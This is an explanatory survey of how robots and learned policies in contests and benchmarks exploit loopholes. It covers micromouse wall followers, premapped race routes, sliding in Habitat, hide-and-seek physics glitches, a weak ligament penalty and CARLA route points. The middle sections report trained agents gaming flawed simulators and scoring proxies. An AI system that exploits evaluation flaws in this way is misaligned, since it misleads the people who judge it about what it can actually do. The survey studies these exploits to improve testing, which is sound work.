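In every square, a right-hand wall follower turns right if it can, otherwise goes straight on, otherwise turns left, and turns back only if all three ways are blocked. Here it visits squares 1, 2, 3, 2, 5, 6 and 9 and then leaves. A left-hand follower takes longer, visiting 1, 2, 5, 4, 7, 4, 5, 6, 9, 8 and 9. The shortest route is 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, but neither robot would find it, however many runs it had.

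The entrance and exit gaps divide the outer wall into two pieces. One runs from the right edge of the entrance, under squares 2 and 3 and up the right side, to the right edge of the exit. The wall between squares 3 and 6 is attached to it. The right-hand follower traces the inner face of this piece, going along one side of any attached wall and back along the other, until it reaches the exit.

The robot cannot get caught in a loop, because it can reach each combination of square and direction of travel from only one previous square and direction. A loop would need a place where the path from the entrance merges with the path from the previous lap. Since the maze is finite, a robot that never loops must eventually come out. It could come back out of the entrance only if the two pieces of wall were joined, but then no route to the exit would exist.

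Now suppose the robot starts in square 1, facing up the page, and the goal is square 5, which is open only towards square 2.

```
+---+---+---+
| 7   8   9 |
+   +---+   +
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
+   +   +   +
| 1   2   3 |
+---+---+---+
```

A right-hand follower visits 2, 3, 6, 9, 8, 7 and 4, returns to 1 and repeats the loop indefinitely. It passes the opening to the goal on every lap but doesn't turn in, because the opening is on its left and it is following the outer wall on its right. A left-hand follower travels the loop in the opposite direction and also misses the goal. The three walls around the goal form an island, which means they don't connect to the outer wall, so a robot following the outer wall never reaches them. A robot that explored both directions from square 2 would find the goal two squares from the start.

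### Moving the goal to the centre

John Billingsley of Portsmouth Polytechnic used this weakness when he set up a European contest for 1980. In *Alternative robotics*, Billingsley (1985) recalled that a fast "dumb" wall follower had outstripped the brighter mice in America. People had tried to outlaw it, he wrote, "but was that really playing the game?" He thought something was wrong with the rules.

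Supporters of a ban could argue that the organisers had asked for a thinking mouse, and that some teams had spent hundreds of hours trying to build one. But the wall followers had broken no rule, and IEEE Spectrum itself said they had got in through a loophole. A ban would also have been hard to define. Every mouse had to sense walls, and Moonlight Flash carried a microprocessor, so judges would have had to inspect the programs to tell which mice were wall followers. Changing the maze so that wall followers could not reach the goal avoided both problems, because anyone could still enter one.

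Billingsley put the goal at the centre of a maze of 16 by 16 squares and surrounded it with closed routes, like the ring of squares in the second maze above. He also published the maze's dimensions and the position of the goal, so any mouse that tracked its own position could legitimately work out the direction of the centre.

Of the nine mice at the London final, only Sterling Mouse reached the centre, and only once. Caplinger (1980), in *On Micromice and the First European Micromouse Competition*, gives its time as 3 minutes 49 seconds, with a two-minute penalty because somebody had handled it. Caplinger judged it both the most primitive entry and the most successful. It felt for walls with strips of brass and headed for the centre, although it sometimes spiralled outwards instead.

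Wall followers could not succeed in the new maze, but the contest was still a poor test of exploring and mapping, because most mice failed at steering first. The Swiss entry, LAMI, went wrong at a taped seam in the floor. Fred's builders had measured how far its wheels skidded when it braked on the practice floor and corrected for this in the program. The official maze had a different surface, so the correction was wrong.

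Another builder, Phil Yeardley, said that "Anybody can write a maze-solving algorithm in a day", according to a New Scientist article reprinted in Robots and Systems' *Micromouse* (2011). This agrees with Boland's view that control was the difficult part. The success of wall followers in 1979 is therefore weak evidence that engineers of the time couldn't write maze-solving programs. The simple machines won partly because they placed lower demands on their motors and sensors.

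The mice soon improved. In a letter of November 1981, which appears in Robots and Systems' *Micromouse* (2007), Billingsley wrote that nine of the 16 mice at that year's final in Paris had shown they could reach the centre within 15 minutes. The organisers therefore chose a very difficult maze for the final, and three mice solved it, the fastest in 45 seconds. In 1984 a mouse called Enterprise covered a shortest path of 70 squares in 27 seconds. At 18 cm per square, that is about 47 cm per second, not far below the average speed of the wall follower Moonlight Flash in 1979.

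In the same letter, Billingsley predicted that organisers would have to divide the mice into classes. British organisers later did this for wall followers. The *UK Micromouse Maze Solver Rules* (2009) provide two simpler contests for them, one for mice that touch the walls and one for mice that sense them without contact. The organisers arrange the maze so that following the left wall leads to the centre. In these contests wall following is the intended task, and a good score is evidence of fast and reliable driving rather than maze solving.

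### Maps that the robot did not make

A mouse that has explored the maze also has a stored map, and on its last run it may use its sensors mainly to stay on course. Using this map is legitimate, unlike the pre-mapping that RoboCupJunior bans, because building the map is part of the intended task.

A mouse's final run would look the same whether it had made its map itself or a person had typed the map in, so organisers have to control when information can enter the mouse. Billingsley's rules for 1981 required officials to cage the mice before unveiling the maze. The rules also did not allow a restart just because a mouse had taken a wrong turning, since such restarts would let a handler do some of the searching. The *UK Micromouse Maze Solver Rules* for the main class allow one minute for adjusting sensors, but forbid the handler to enter anything about the layout or choose a strategy. The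 mouse itself must also decide when to stop exploring and make a fast run.

These British rules also charge for exploration. The score for each run is

score = run time + (search time ÷ 30) + any penalty for touching the mouse.

A mouse that explores for four minutes and then takes 20 seconds to reach the centre scores 20 + 240/30 = 28 seconds. With a map supplied in advance, it could have scored about 20. Because the search time is divided by 30, a mouse loses little by exploring properly, whereas a prize for the first run penalised exploration heavily.

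### Published tables and short matches

Micromouse organisers could hide the maze until the mice were ready, but many student contests publish the table's layout months ahead. Croxell and colleagues found that teams then program the robot for that table. They describe RoboCraft 2004, in which robots had to collect golf balls and deliver them to goals. The arena was more complex than the table used the year before in Robo Pong, a ball-flinging contest, but the two finalists were still almost identical, and both used open-loop control based on the known locations of the objects.

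The 2006 Beyond Botball winners, whose three robots had only touch sensors, also divided up the work. One robot carried balls from one bin to the other side, another tried to put balls into a hopper, and the third removed the plush figure. The robots did not communicate, and none had to decide which job to do next. Croxell's team entered a robot that found the balls with a camera and chose from a set of behaviours to suit each opponent. The team found that its robot could not both defend against three robots and score points in the time available.

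Random placement did not prevent this in that year's can-sorting contest run by the IEEE, an engineers' association. The organisers put cans of four colours into rooms at random, but each can started inside a black circle and the course had lines to follow. The line followers with wide claws therefore had to check a can's colour but did not have to search for one. Croxell and colleagues write that the winner was the robot with the fastest claw and motors.

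They blame time limits above all. Sensing and deciding take time, and teams that attempted complicated sensing often failed to finish. The limit can determine which approach scores higher. Suppose there are twelve objects. One robot replays stored movements, spends 10 seconds on each object and misses a quarter of them. Another looks for each object, spends 20 seconds on each and never misses. In a two-minute match, the first collects nine and the second six. In four minutes, the second collects all twelve, while the first still has nine unless it goes back for the ones it missed.

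The static arena matters just as much, because stored movements fail when something is out of place. Croxell and colleagues saw that a robot could fail at its task after an opponent merely clipped it, because it was no longer where its program assumed. These collisions are better evidence of dependence on the fixed layout than the final rankings, because they moved the robot in the middle of a match.

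The evidence that time matters is weaker. It comes from a few contests and from a team that lost to simpler robots, and a complicated robot can fail because it is unreliable or because it is slow. The micromouse results suggest that both play a part. European mice had plenty of time in 1980, but nearly all failed. A year later they had 15 minutes to explore and make runs, and with better steering more than half could reach the centre.

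### A mapped half-marathon

The second humanoid half-marathon in Beijing's E-Town district, on 19 April 2026, had more than 100 teams. The previous year's winner had followed a person with a signalling device. In 2026, about 40% of the robots ran autonomously, over the same 21 km as the remotely controlled ones. To encourage autonomy, the organisers introduced a rule that multiplied the remotely controlled robots' times by 1.2. They also limited human intervention in the autonomous class to four kinds of situation (李, 2026, *从能跑能跳到能干活,2026机器人半马释放产业升级信号*).

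The rule multiplying remotely controlled robots' times by 1.2 determined the winner. A remotely controlled robot from the phone maker Honor crossed the line first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The multiplier raised its time to about 57 minutes and 59 seconds. The championship went to another Honor robot, a Lightning model, which navigated autonomously and finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. A remotely controlled robot would have needed to finish in about 42 minutes to beat it.

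Lightning's time was also almost seven minutes faster than the human world record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, called the race a publicity stunt in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). He objected that the course was "all premapped", whereas people who run a marathon "don't know where the track is". He also pointed to the support crews and said the robots had shown no ability to move safely among people.

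In a notice published months before the race, the Beijing government (2025) said that barriers or planted strips would separate the robots from the human runners, and promised each team an assistant whose services would include mapping the course. A stored map was therefore an accepted aid, and using it was not cheating. As with the guide in 2025, whether it was a shortcut depends on what people take the result to mean.

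A robot with a map of the route does not have to work out which street to take, but it still has to estimate its position, steer along the road and keep its balance. Alan Fern, who trains two-legged robots at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that this counts as autonomy for the particular task, and compared it to a car that can follow its lane. He would have found it more interesting to see a robot cross a crowded market in a place it had never been.

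Brooks's comparison with people is a little unfair, because human runners also have a marked route and can study it beforehand. His objection is stronger as a point about what we can infer from the Beijing result. Someone who has run one half-marathon could run another in a different city the next month, following only the signs and the other runners. The result does not show whether Lightning could do the same, because every robot ran on the prepared course. The multiplier does not show this either, since it penalised robots that had a human driver but did not distinguish robots that relied heavily on a stored route from those that could have found their own way.

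The organisers described the race to 李 as an extreme test of motion control, endurance, cooling and reliability as well as navigation, on public roads with slopes, sharp bends, manhole covers and both hard and soft surfaces. One organiser said the first race had proved that robots could run a half-marathon, and the second was meant to encourage autonomous running. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) similarly calls the race a "limit test" of how far the technology has moved from the laboratory towards commercial use.

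The result supports most of this case. The winning time fell from 2 hours and 40 minutes to 50 minutes in a year, and a map does not cool motors or keep a robot upright. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that keeping a robot running for so long is really hard and that cooling is the bottleneck over such distances. Honor's robot used liquid cooling. Fern attributed the improvement to good engineering and investment, not to a scientific advance.

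The organisers' claim is weaker on navigation. 李 writes that robots were now really watching the road and deciding how to run. They may have been, but the race required few decisions. A robot guide dog from the mapping company Amap, which was not part of the race, was a better example of that ability. Near the finish, it led a visually impaired man through a dense crowd and narrow passages to a refreshment stand without a preset route.

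Another Beijing event has since treated steering differently in different races. In June 2026, the organisers of the World Humanoid Robot Games announced that the 400 metres, the 1,500 metres and the 4 × 100 metres relay would be fully autonomous. They dropped the multiplier from the obstacle race because they wanted that race to measure how well a robot gets over rough ground (阳, 2026, *机器人“全自主”奔跑！世界人形机器人运动会再升级*), and it matters little for that purpose who does the steering.

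## Flaws in simulated physics

A simulator includes only the physics that somebody has programmed, and a robot can learn to exploit a mistake in that program. In a competition on a road in Beijing, gravity and friction apply whether or not the organisers thought about them.

Many contests for learned policies still take place in simulators because training takes so many attempts. *Habitat* (2019), which introduced one such simulator, gives the usual reasons for using them: they can run much faster than real time and on many computers at once, and they make training safe, cheap and easy to compare. In a later experiment with Habitat, each policy trained for 500 million steps. The real robot needed about six minutes for a trial of up to 200 steps, so the same training would have taken it at least 28 years.

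Fast simulators have to simplify. For example, the tendons in a recent contest in controlling simulated muscles are infinitely stiff, according to *MyoChallenge 2025* (2026), whereas real tendons stretch. A simplification like this does little harm until a policy can gain from it.

### Why training finds the errors

Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek, with boxes, ramps and walls to move around. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let players apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it.

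Human players would probably not try to push a ramp through a wall, because they know walls are solid. A learned policy is limited only by the rules programmed into the simulation. Early in training its actions are close to random, so sooner or later a simulated player presses a ramp into a corner at an odd angle. If that helps its team, training reinforces the move. The training algorithm cannot distinguish using a ramp cleverly from exploiting a fault in the collision code.

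Policies can also exploit flaws in a simulator that is a neural network trained to imitate a game. In another case from Dharna and colleagues, a policy trained inside a learned copy of Doom found ways of moving that made the monsters' fireballs go out as they formed, which does not happen in the real game.

### The 2019 Habitat Challenge

Habitat simulates robots moving through 3D scans of real buildings. AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2019* tested point-goal navigation, in which a robot starts in an unfamiliar building and must reach given coordinates, such as five metres north and three metres west of the start.

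The simulated robot was a cylinder 20 cm wide and 1.5 m tall, with a camera. It could move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it always moved exactly as commanded. An idealised sensor gave it the exact direction and distance of the goal at every step. The robot had no map, and the sensor, like the infrared beacon of 1993, showed where the goal was but not how to get past the walls.

The organisers ranked entries by success weighted by path length (SPL):

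SPL = (1/*N*) × Σ *S*ᵢ × *l*ᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, *l*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of trials, *S*ᵢ is 1 if the robot stopped close enough to the goal in trial *i* and 0 otherwise, *l*ᵢ is the length of the shortest possible path, and *p*ᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that travels 8 metres to a goal 6 metres away scores 6/8 = 0.75 for that trial. The best entry scored 0.948 with a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in view, and 0.805 with a colour camera alone.

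### How sliding shortened the path

When a robot in the 2019 simulator drove into an obstacle, it slid along the surface instead of stopping. Many video games work this way because it makes control smoother for human players. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) found in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that learned policies used sliding to take paths that a real robot could not follow.

For example, a hypothetical robot of negligible width is touching one side of a box, 20 cm from the corner, and needs to get around to the next side.

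1. The policy points the robot diagonally through the corner of the box and chooses "forward 25 cm".
2. The simulator detects a collision and slides the robot along the box, 20 cm to the corner and then 15 cm along the next side.
3. The simulator adds the straight-line distance between the old and new positions to the path length. This is √(20² + 15²) = 25 cm, although the robot has travelled 35 cm.

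The recorded path now goes through the box. A real robot's bump sensor would have stopped it at the second step, forcing it to turn away, drive past the corner and turn back. The missing 10 cm cannot raise a trial's score above 1, because the formula divides by the larger of *p*ᵢ and *l*ᵢ, but it can offset a detour elsewhere.

Sliding also helps a robot that hits a wall while steering straight for the goal. A robot that pushes against the wall at an angle slides along it, often to the end.

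### A real room and its copy

Kadian and colleagues tested whether results in the Habitat simulator predict results on a real robot. They arranged tall cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre room in easy, medium and hard layouts, then scanned each layout and loaded it into the simulator. They used a LoCoBot, a small wheeled research robot, and matched the simulated robot's size and camera to it. They also increased the turn angle from 10 to 30 degrees.

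The team trained nine policies without any data from the room. Three used a depth camera, three used a colour camera, and three used depth estimated from the colour image by another network. In each group, one policy trained under the challenge's conditions, with sliding on and exact movements. The other two trained with sliding off and random movement errors, one at half the level that other researchers had measured on real robots and the other at the full level.

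Each policy drove between five pairs of points in each layout, three times. That makes 9 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 405 trials on the real robot and the same number in simulation. The real trials took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute. A laser scanner tracked the real robot to within about 7 cm, accurate enough to judge whether it had stopped within 20 cm of the goal.

To compare the two sets of results, Kadian and colleagues defined a sim-versus-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). If policy *i* scores *s*ᵢ in simulation and *r*ᵢ in reality, and *s̄* and *r̄* are the averages over all policies, then

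SRCC = Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / √[Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² × Σ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)²].

The SRCC is the ordinary Pearson correlation. Suppose three policies succeed in 70%, 80% and 90% of simulated trials, and in 40%, 60% and 50% of real ones. The averages are 80% and 50%, so the differences from the average are −10, 0 and 10 in simulation and −10, 10 and 0 in reality. The products of the paired differences add up to 100, and the squared differences add up to 200 in each set, so the SRCC is 100/√(200 × 200) = 0.5.

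If the real results had been 40%, 50% and 60%, the SRCC would have been 1, even though every policy would have done 30 percentage points worse in reality than in simulation. A simulator can therefore be unrealistic and still be a good guide to which policy is better.

### What changed when sliding was off

With sliding on, as in the 2019 challenge, the SRCC was only 0.18 for success rate and 0.603 for SPL. The figure for success is so low partly because all but one of the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated trial, and such similar scores could predict little of the wide variation in real success rates. SPL varied more between policies, so its coefficient is probably the fairer measure of how misleading the simulator was.

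Kadian and colleagues then looked for the simulator settings that best predicted the real results. They tested sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of random movement error. Turning sliding off and using no movement error worked best, raising the SRCC to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. The challenge had not used movement errors either, so the whole improvement came from turning sliding off. The team suspected that its model of movement errors did not match the real robot's movement.

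The SPL results for the nine policies show the effect in more detail.

| Camera input | Training conditions | Real robot | Simulation, sliding on | Simulation, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Sliding, no errors | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Depth | No sliding, half errors | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth | No sliding, full errors | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Estimated depth | Sliding, no errors | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
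| Estimated depth | No sliding, half errors | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Estimated depth | No sliding, full errors | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Colour | Sliding, no errors | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Colour | No sliding, half errors | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour | No sliding, full errors | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

Among the policies with estimated depth, the one trained with sliding scored highest under the challenge's rules, at 0.80 against 0.75. On the real robot it scored 0.58, below the 0.66 of the policy trained with full errors, and their order in simulation was the same once sliding was turned off. Across all nine policies, turning sliding off reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from nine to five out of 36.

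Sliding raised the scores of nearly all the policies, including most of those that had never trained with it, so some of the benefit came from leniency towards robots that bumped into things. In a larger test on scanned buildings, the policies trained with sliding lost an average of 0.27 when it was switched off, compared with 0.17 for the others. This suggests the first group had learned to rely on sliding, although the two groups had also trained with different movement errors.

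In tests in this room, the three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the real robot, compared with 0.55 for the other six. These results don't support Kadian and colleagues' claim that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world. The researchers have much better evidence that sliding inflated the simulated scores and mixed up the rankings.

That evidence comes from nine policies that the researchers trained, not from the challenge entries. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.55 to 0.75 for the coefficient of 0.18, and about 0.41 to 0.97 for the coefficient of 0.844. A room with cardboard boxes is also simpler than most buildings. Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*, ran the same task on a LoCoBot in a furnished castle and a modern office. In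 the castle, a policy trained in neither building succeeded in 73% of simulated trials and all the real ones. In the office, it succeeded in all the simulated trials but half the real ones. These figures are rough because each building had 10 or 11 routes, but they show that one simulator can underestimate a policy's success in one place and overestimate it in another.

A drop in performance on a real robot can have causes other than a physics exploit. At the AI Driving Olympics in 2018, the five best entrants in simulation then drove small real cars, and most runs covered no more than three tiles of road. *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (2019) suggests differences in lighting and the cheering crowd in the background as likely causes, and adds that some finalists seemed to have fitted their programs too closely to the simulator. In Habitat, the researchers could identify sliding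 as a cause because they changed only that setting and kept the policies the same.

They also checked whether the task needed a learned policy. They programmed a robot with a full map to head straight for the goal and, when it met a wall, to follow it in the shorter direction. This ideal wall follower scored 0.46 in the scanned buildings, compared with 0.59 for one of the learned policies with sliding disabled. On routes longer than 10 metres, it scored 0.05, compared with 0.23 for the learned policy.

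### The new rules of 2020

The organisers switched sliding off for the next contest. According to AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020), they also added random errors to the robot's movements and camera images, removed the sensor that gave the goal's exact direction, and made the robot too wide for many of the 2019 routes. The best entry had an SPL of 0.21 and reached the goal in 28% of trials.

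Sliding accounts for only part of the fall from 0.948 to 0.21. A robot without the position sensor has to work out from its camera how far it has moved, and the movement errors make this harder. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques* ties the earlier near-perfect results to exact movements, clean images and perfect knowledge of position. Kadian and colleagues' results give a better indication of sliding's effect, because the score of their depth-camera policy trained under the 2019 conditions fell from 0.66 to 0.35 in the scanned buildings when only sliding changed.

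The organisers added movement errors because no real robot moves exactly as commanded. The errors came from the same measurements that Kadian and colleagues had used, even though their simulator had predicted the real robot's behaviour best without such errors. An inaccurate model of the errors could make the contest harder without making its results a better predictor of real-world performance.

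A new contest that year, in which robots had to find objects such as chairs, also prevented them from sliding along obstacles they hit. The robots still had a perfect position sensor and moved without errors. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) cites the 2019 problem as the reason for the collision rule.

### A published method that still used sliding

Sliding remained on by default in Habitat, so researchers had to switch it off. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025), Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf found a published method that still had sliding turned on.

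In image-goal navigation, the robot gets a picture taken at the goal instead of coordinates, and must compare that picture with its camera view to work out which way to go. A method called DEBiT, which first trains a large network to judge the relative positions of two cameras from their pictures, had a reported success rate of 94%. FGPrompt, a much smaller network that learns from navigation rewards alone, had a reported rate of 92%, which suggested that the separate training might be unnecessary.

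Monaci and colleagues examined the code for six navigation methods and found that five switched sliding off. FGPrompt's code contained a file that would have done so, but no other part of the program appeared to use it. The researchers ran the program and confirmed that sliding was on in both training and testing. They then retrained both designs under identical conditions, with these success rates:

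| Training | Testing | FGPrompt's design | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on | Sliding on | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Sliding on | Sliding off | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Sliding on, then off | Sliding off | 65.7% | 79.6% |
| Sliding off | Sliding off | 31.7% | 81.7% |

Switching sliding off only for the test lowered the success rate of FGPrompt's design by 29 percentage points, or about a third. Removing sliding from training as well lowered it by 52 points, or more than 60%. These figures are for the retrained version, which did not quite reach the published 92%.

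When trained with sliding, DEBiT depended on it just as much, losing 31 points when tested without it. Unlike FGPrompt's design, however, DEBiT could learn the task nearly as well without sliding. The comparison with sliding on had therefore made the separate training look much less useful than it was.

Oddly, FGPrompt's design did better in tests without sliding if it had been trained with sliding. Monaci and colleagues think that a policy early in training that can't slide keeps getting stuck and rarely reaches the last few metres, so it seldom gets to compare the goal picture with a view of the goal. They confirmed that such policies got stuck. They also tested whether the trained networks could judge the relative camera position of two images to within two metres and 20 degrees. The network trained with sliding did so for 41.6% of image pairs, and the one trained without it for 31.9%.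 Training with sliding therefore helped the network learn something it could use elsewhere, even though sliding was a shortcut during the test.

### Running with cheap ligaments

The Learning to Run contest of 2017 had a different kind of flaw. Its 442 teams had to make a simulated human body, with 18 muscles, run as far as possible in ten seconds over a course of soft balls fixed to the ground. Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Run challenge*, explain that the organisers wanted realistic movement and therefore deducted points for straining the ligaments, which stop joints from bending too far. The score after time *T* was

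score = *X*(*T*) − λ ∫₀ᵀ √*L*(*t*) d*t*,

where *X* is the distance in metres, *L* is the sum of the squared ligament forces, and λ sets the size of the penalty. By mistake, the organisers set λ far too low, at 10⁻⁷. If √*L* had stayed at 10,000 newtons for the whole ten seconds, slightly more than the strongest muscle in the model could produce at a fixed length, the runner would have lost 10⁻⁷ × 10,000 × 10 = 0.01 metres. The best scores were above 40.

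A simulated runner could strain its joints with little penalty. The organisers later compared the entries with recordings of people and found that the simulated runners' knees were too bent when the foot landed. They did not test whether the weak penalty caused this, and the simplified body or the training methods could also have contributed.

*Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty et al., 2018) includes an account from a team whose runner learned to step on large obstacles instead of avoiding them, which the team called "a really smart trick". The obstacles were balls, and the simulator let a foot sink partly into a ball and pushed it back out with a force proportional to the overlap. But people step on obstacles too, and the organisers had added the balls to make the ground uneven, so this was a shortcut only if the runner gained something from the balls that real ground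 would not provide.

The organisers also saw a use for such behaviour. They wanted a body model that could eventually help predict how a patient would walk after surgery, and they noted that reinforcement learning is good at exposing a model's mistaken assumptions.

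## Inputs that give away part of the answer

Even a simulator with perfect physics can spoil a test, because it holds exact facts that a real robot would have to work out, such as its own position. Organisers often give entrants some of these facts so that a contest can concentrate on one ability. Recorded drives raise a similar problem because they include the car's speed and whether the driver had begun to brake. Training makes a model rely on whichever inputs best predict the right action, so it can use this data where the organisers meant it to use the camera images.

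### Crossing a house without seeing it

The simulated robots in the 2019 Habitat Challenge had a camera and a perfect position sensor. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained robots for the same task with only the position sensor and no map. At each step, the robot received the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to the start. It could make the same movements as in the challenge and had 2,000 steps to stop within 20 cm of the goal.

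In houses they had never trained in, the blind robots reached the goal in 95.1% of trials. A robot with a depth camera, which other researchers had trained on a larger set of buildings, reached it in 94.0%, and the difference is within the margin of error. The camera made the routes shorter. Success weighted by path length (SPL) was 0.83 with the camera and 0.63 without it.

The blind robots spent most of each trial close to a wall. They received no collision signal, but they could detect collisions from the position sensor, because a robot that tried to move 25 cm and moved less had hit something. Wijmans and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect from a robot's memory whether its last move had ended in a collision, and it was right 98% of the time.

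The learned policy did more than follow walls. For comparison, the researchers ran an ideal wall follower, like the one Kadian and colleagues had used, and told it the shorter way round each wall. It always reached the goal, but its SPL was only 0.46. The learned policy had a higher SPL without this help because it remembered where it had been. With no memory, it almost never reached the goal, and its results improved as its memory grew, up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel.

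To find out what the memory contained, the researchers copied it from a robot that had reached its goal into a second robot, which they had trained to use such memories. The second robot started from the same point and went to the same goal. Its SPL was 0.85, compared with 0.63 for the first robot, because it left out detours and cut through places the first robot had never visited. The copied memory accounted for only part of this gain, since second robots that started with an empty memory scored only 0.13 lower. The copied memory was just as useful for the return journey, so it was more than a list of movements to replay.

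They also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the memory. On average, the overlap between predicted and true free space was 32.5% of the area covered by either, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained robot. The drawings are rough and rely partly on what the drawing network had learned about houses in general, such as that a corridor has parallel walls. Together with the copied memories, they are still good evidence that the robots stored something like a map. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of such maps in robots with depth cameras, and suspect that a camera allows easier solutions.

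This is hard to call a shortcut if the contest was about planning a route from a known position. The organisers supplied the sensor on purpose, and the sightless robots still had to discover the walls and remember them. But 95% success in unfamiliar houses is not evidence that a robot can see where it is going, though many people would take it that way. Robots would also not have their exact position in most real buildings, which *OctoNav* (2025) gives as the reason the Habitat organisers withdrew the sensor in 2020.

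In the main tests, the coordinates were measured from the robot's starting position, so the same pair of numbers meant a different place each time. In a further experiment, Wijmans and colleagues trained a robot in a single house with fixed coordinates, and it learned a clear shortcut. It memorized the shortest paths instead of following walls, and it succeeded in every trial in that house and in none elsewhere.

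Exact position was still the standard setting for this task in Habitat in 2025, according to *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025), but several recent projects give the robot less:

- In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026), the robot receives a noisy distance and direction to the goal.
- In *LoGoPlanner* (2025), it has to work out its own position from colour and depth images.
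- In *GUIDE* (2026), a legged robot learns where the goal is only once, at the start, and must then keep track of its own movements.

Another response is to stop giving the goal as coordinates. Batra and colleagues recommended requiring robots in object-finding contests to recognise the object by sight, so a robot that cannot see would not know where to go. Policies that steer to coordinates remain useful as components. In *Memory Over Maps* (2026), one part of the system locates the object and passes the location to such a policy. Before letting the robot stop, the program checks the depth image to confirm that the object is in view.

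### Route points in the middle of the lane

CARLA is a driving simulator in which research groups compete on a public leaderboard. The car must follow a route through a town with traffic. Its driving score is the share of the route it completes, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. The organisers describe the route as a list of points, about 30 metres apart on average and up to 50. These points are meant to tell the car which way to go, and they replaced commands such as "turn right at the next junction", which some earlier systems used.

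Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, noticed that the leading cars stayed on their routes better than expected. These cars learned by imitating recordings of an expert program that was nearly always in the right place. Errors usually build up with this kind of learning, because a small steering mistake takes the car somewhere the recordings don't cover, where its next decision is likely to be worse. Yet the leading cars repeatedly recovered on routes of about 1.5 km.

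The researchers suspected that the route points gave away part of the answer, because each one lies exactly in the centre of the lane. They trained TransFuser, a well-known system, with either the points or plain commands, and tested it in two towns that were not used in its training. For one version, they also added training images from a camera shifted and rotated at random, a standard way to teach recovery.

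| Directions given to the car | Route completed | Driving score | Serious route deviations per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 56% | 32 | 0.86 |
| Commands, with shifted images | 54% | 35 | 0.99 |
| Route points | 84% | 39 | 0.00 |

The driving scores varied by up to nine points between training runs, so they don't distinguish the three versions, but the other two columns do. The cars with route points had no deviations, defined here as taking a wrong turn or straying more than 30 metres from the lane.

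Jaeger and colleagues then forced cars out of their lane and found that they planned paths to the nearest route point. In the recordings the cars had learned from, the expert's path always passed through the next route point, so heading for that point matched every example.

In the two sketches below, C is the car and P is the next route point. The lines show the centre of the lane, and the dots show the path of a car that heads straight for P.

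```
P           P-----------+
|.             .        |
| .               .     |
|  .                 .  |
|   C                   C
```

On the left, the car has drifted off a straight lane. If it is *e* metres to one side and the point is *d* metres ahead, its distance from the centre after it has advanced *x* metres is

offset = *e* × (1 − *x*/*d*).

A car that is 1 metre right of centre, with the next point 10 metres ahead, steers about six degrees to the left. It is 50 cm off after 5 metres and back in the centre when it reaches the point, so the error resets at every point. A car whose heading is wrong by two degrees would be about 52 metres off course after 1.5 km, but only about 1 metre off after the 30 metres between two points.

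On the right, the lane turns a corner before it reaches the point. If the corner is 15 metres ahead and the point is 15 metres beyond it, the straight line to the point is 21 metres long instead of 30, and halfway along it the car is 7.5 metres from the centre of the lane, about two lane widths. Heading straight for the point fails when the lane bends between the car and the point, which is more likely if the point is far away. On a straight road, a far point does no harm and just brings the car back more slowly.

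Real corners are rounder than this, and the cars only steered partly towards the point, but that was enough to send two leading systems, TransFuser and TCP, into the opposing lane. TransFuser also drew a map of the road as a side task, and in this situation the map was fairly accurate even though the car's planned path left the road.

The researchers traced part of the problem to a step that averaged the image features over the whole scene, which discarded information about where things were. When they replaced it with a component that keeps locations, the car completed 93% of the route instead of 84%, and its collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per km. Adding the shifted images lowered that rate to 0.10.

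Steering by the points meets both conditions for a shortcut. The organisers meant them as directions, but cars also used them to find the middle of the lane, and a car retrained without them followed its route much less well. Outside the simulator, a navigation system may not locate the centre of the lane as precisely, and a car that followed a misplaced point would steer out of its lane.

Later cars from the same research group kept the route points. One came second among sensor-based cars in the 2024 CARLA Challenge (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024, *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*). *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) found that cars of this kind were still biased towards the points even when they had a good representation of the scene. If the point lay in the next lane or inside an obstacle, the car steered sharply towards it and ignored other traffic.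 If the point was behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout, the car failed to plan a coherent path.

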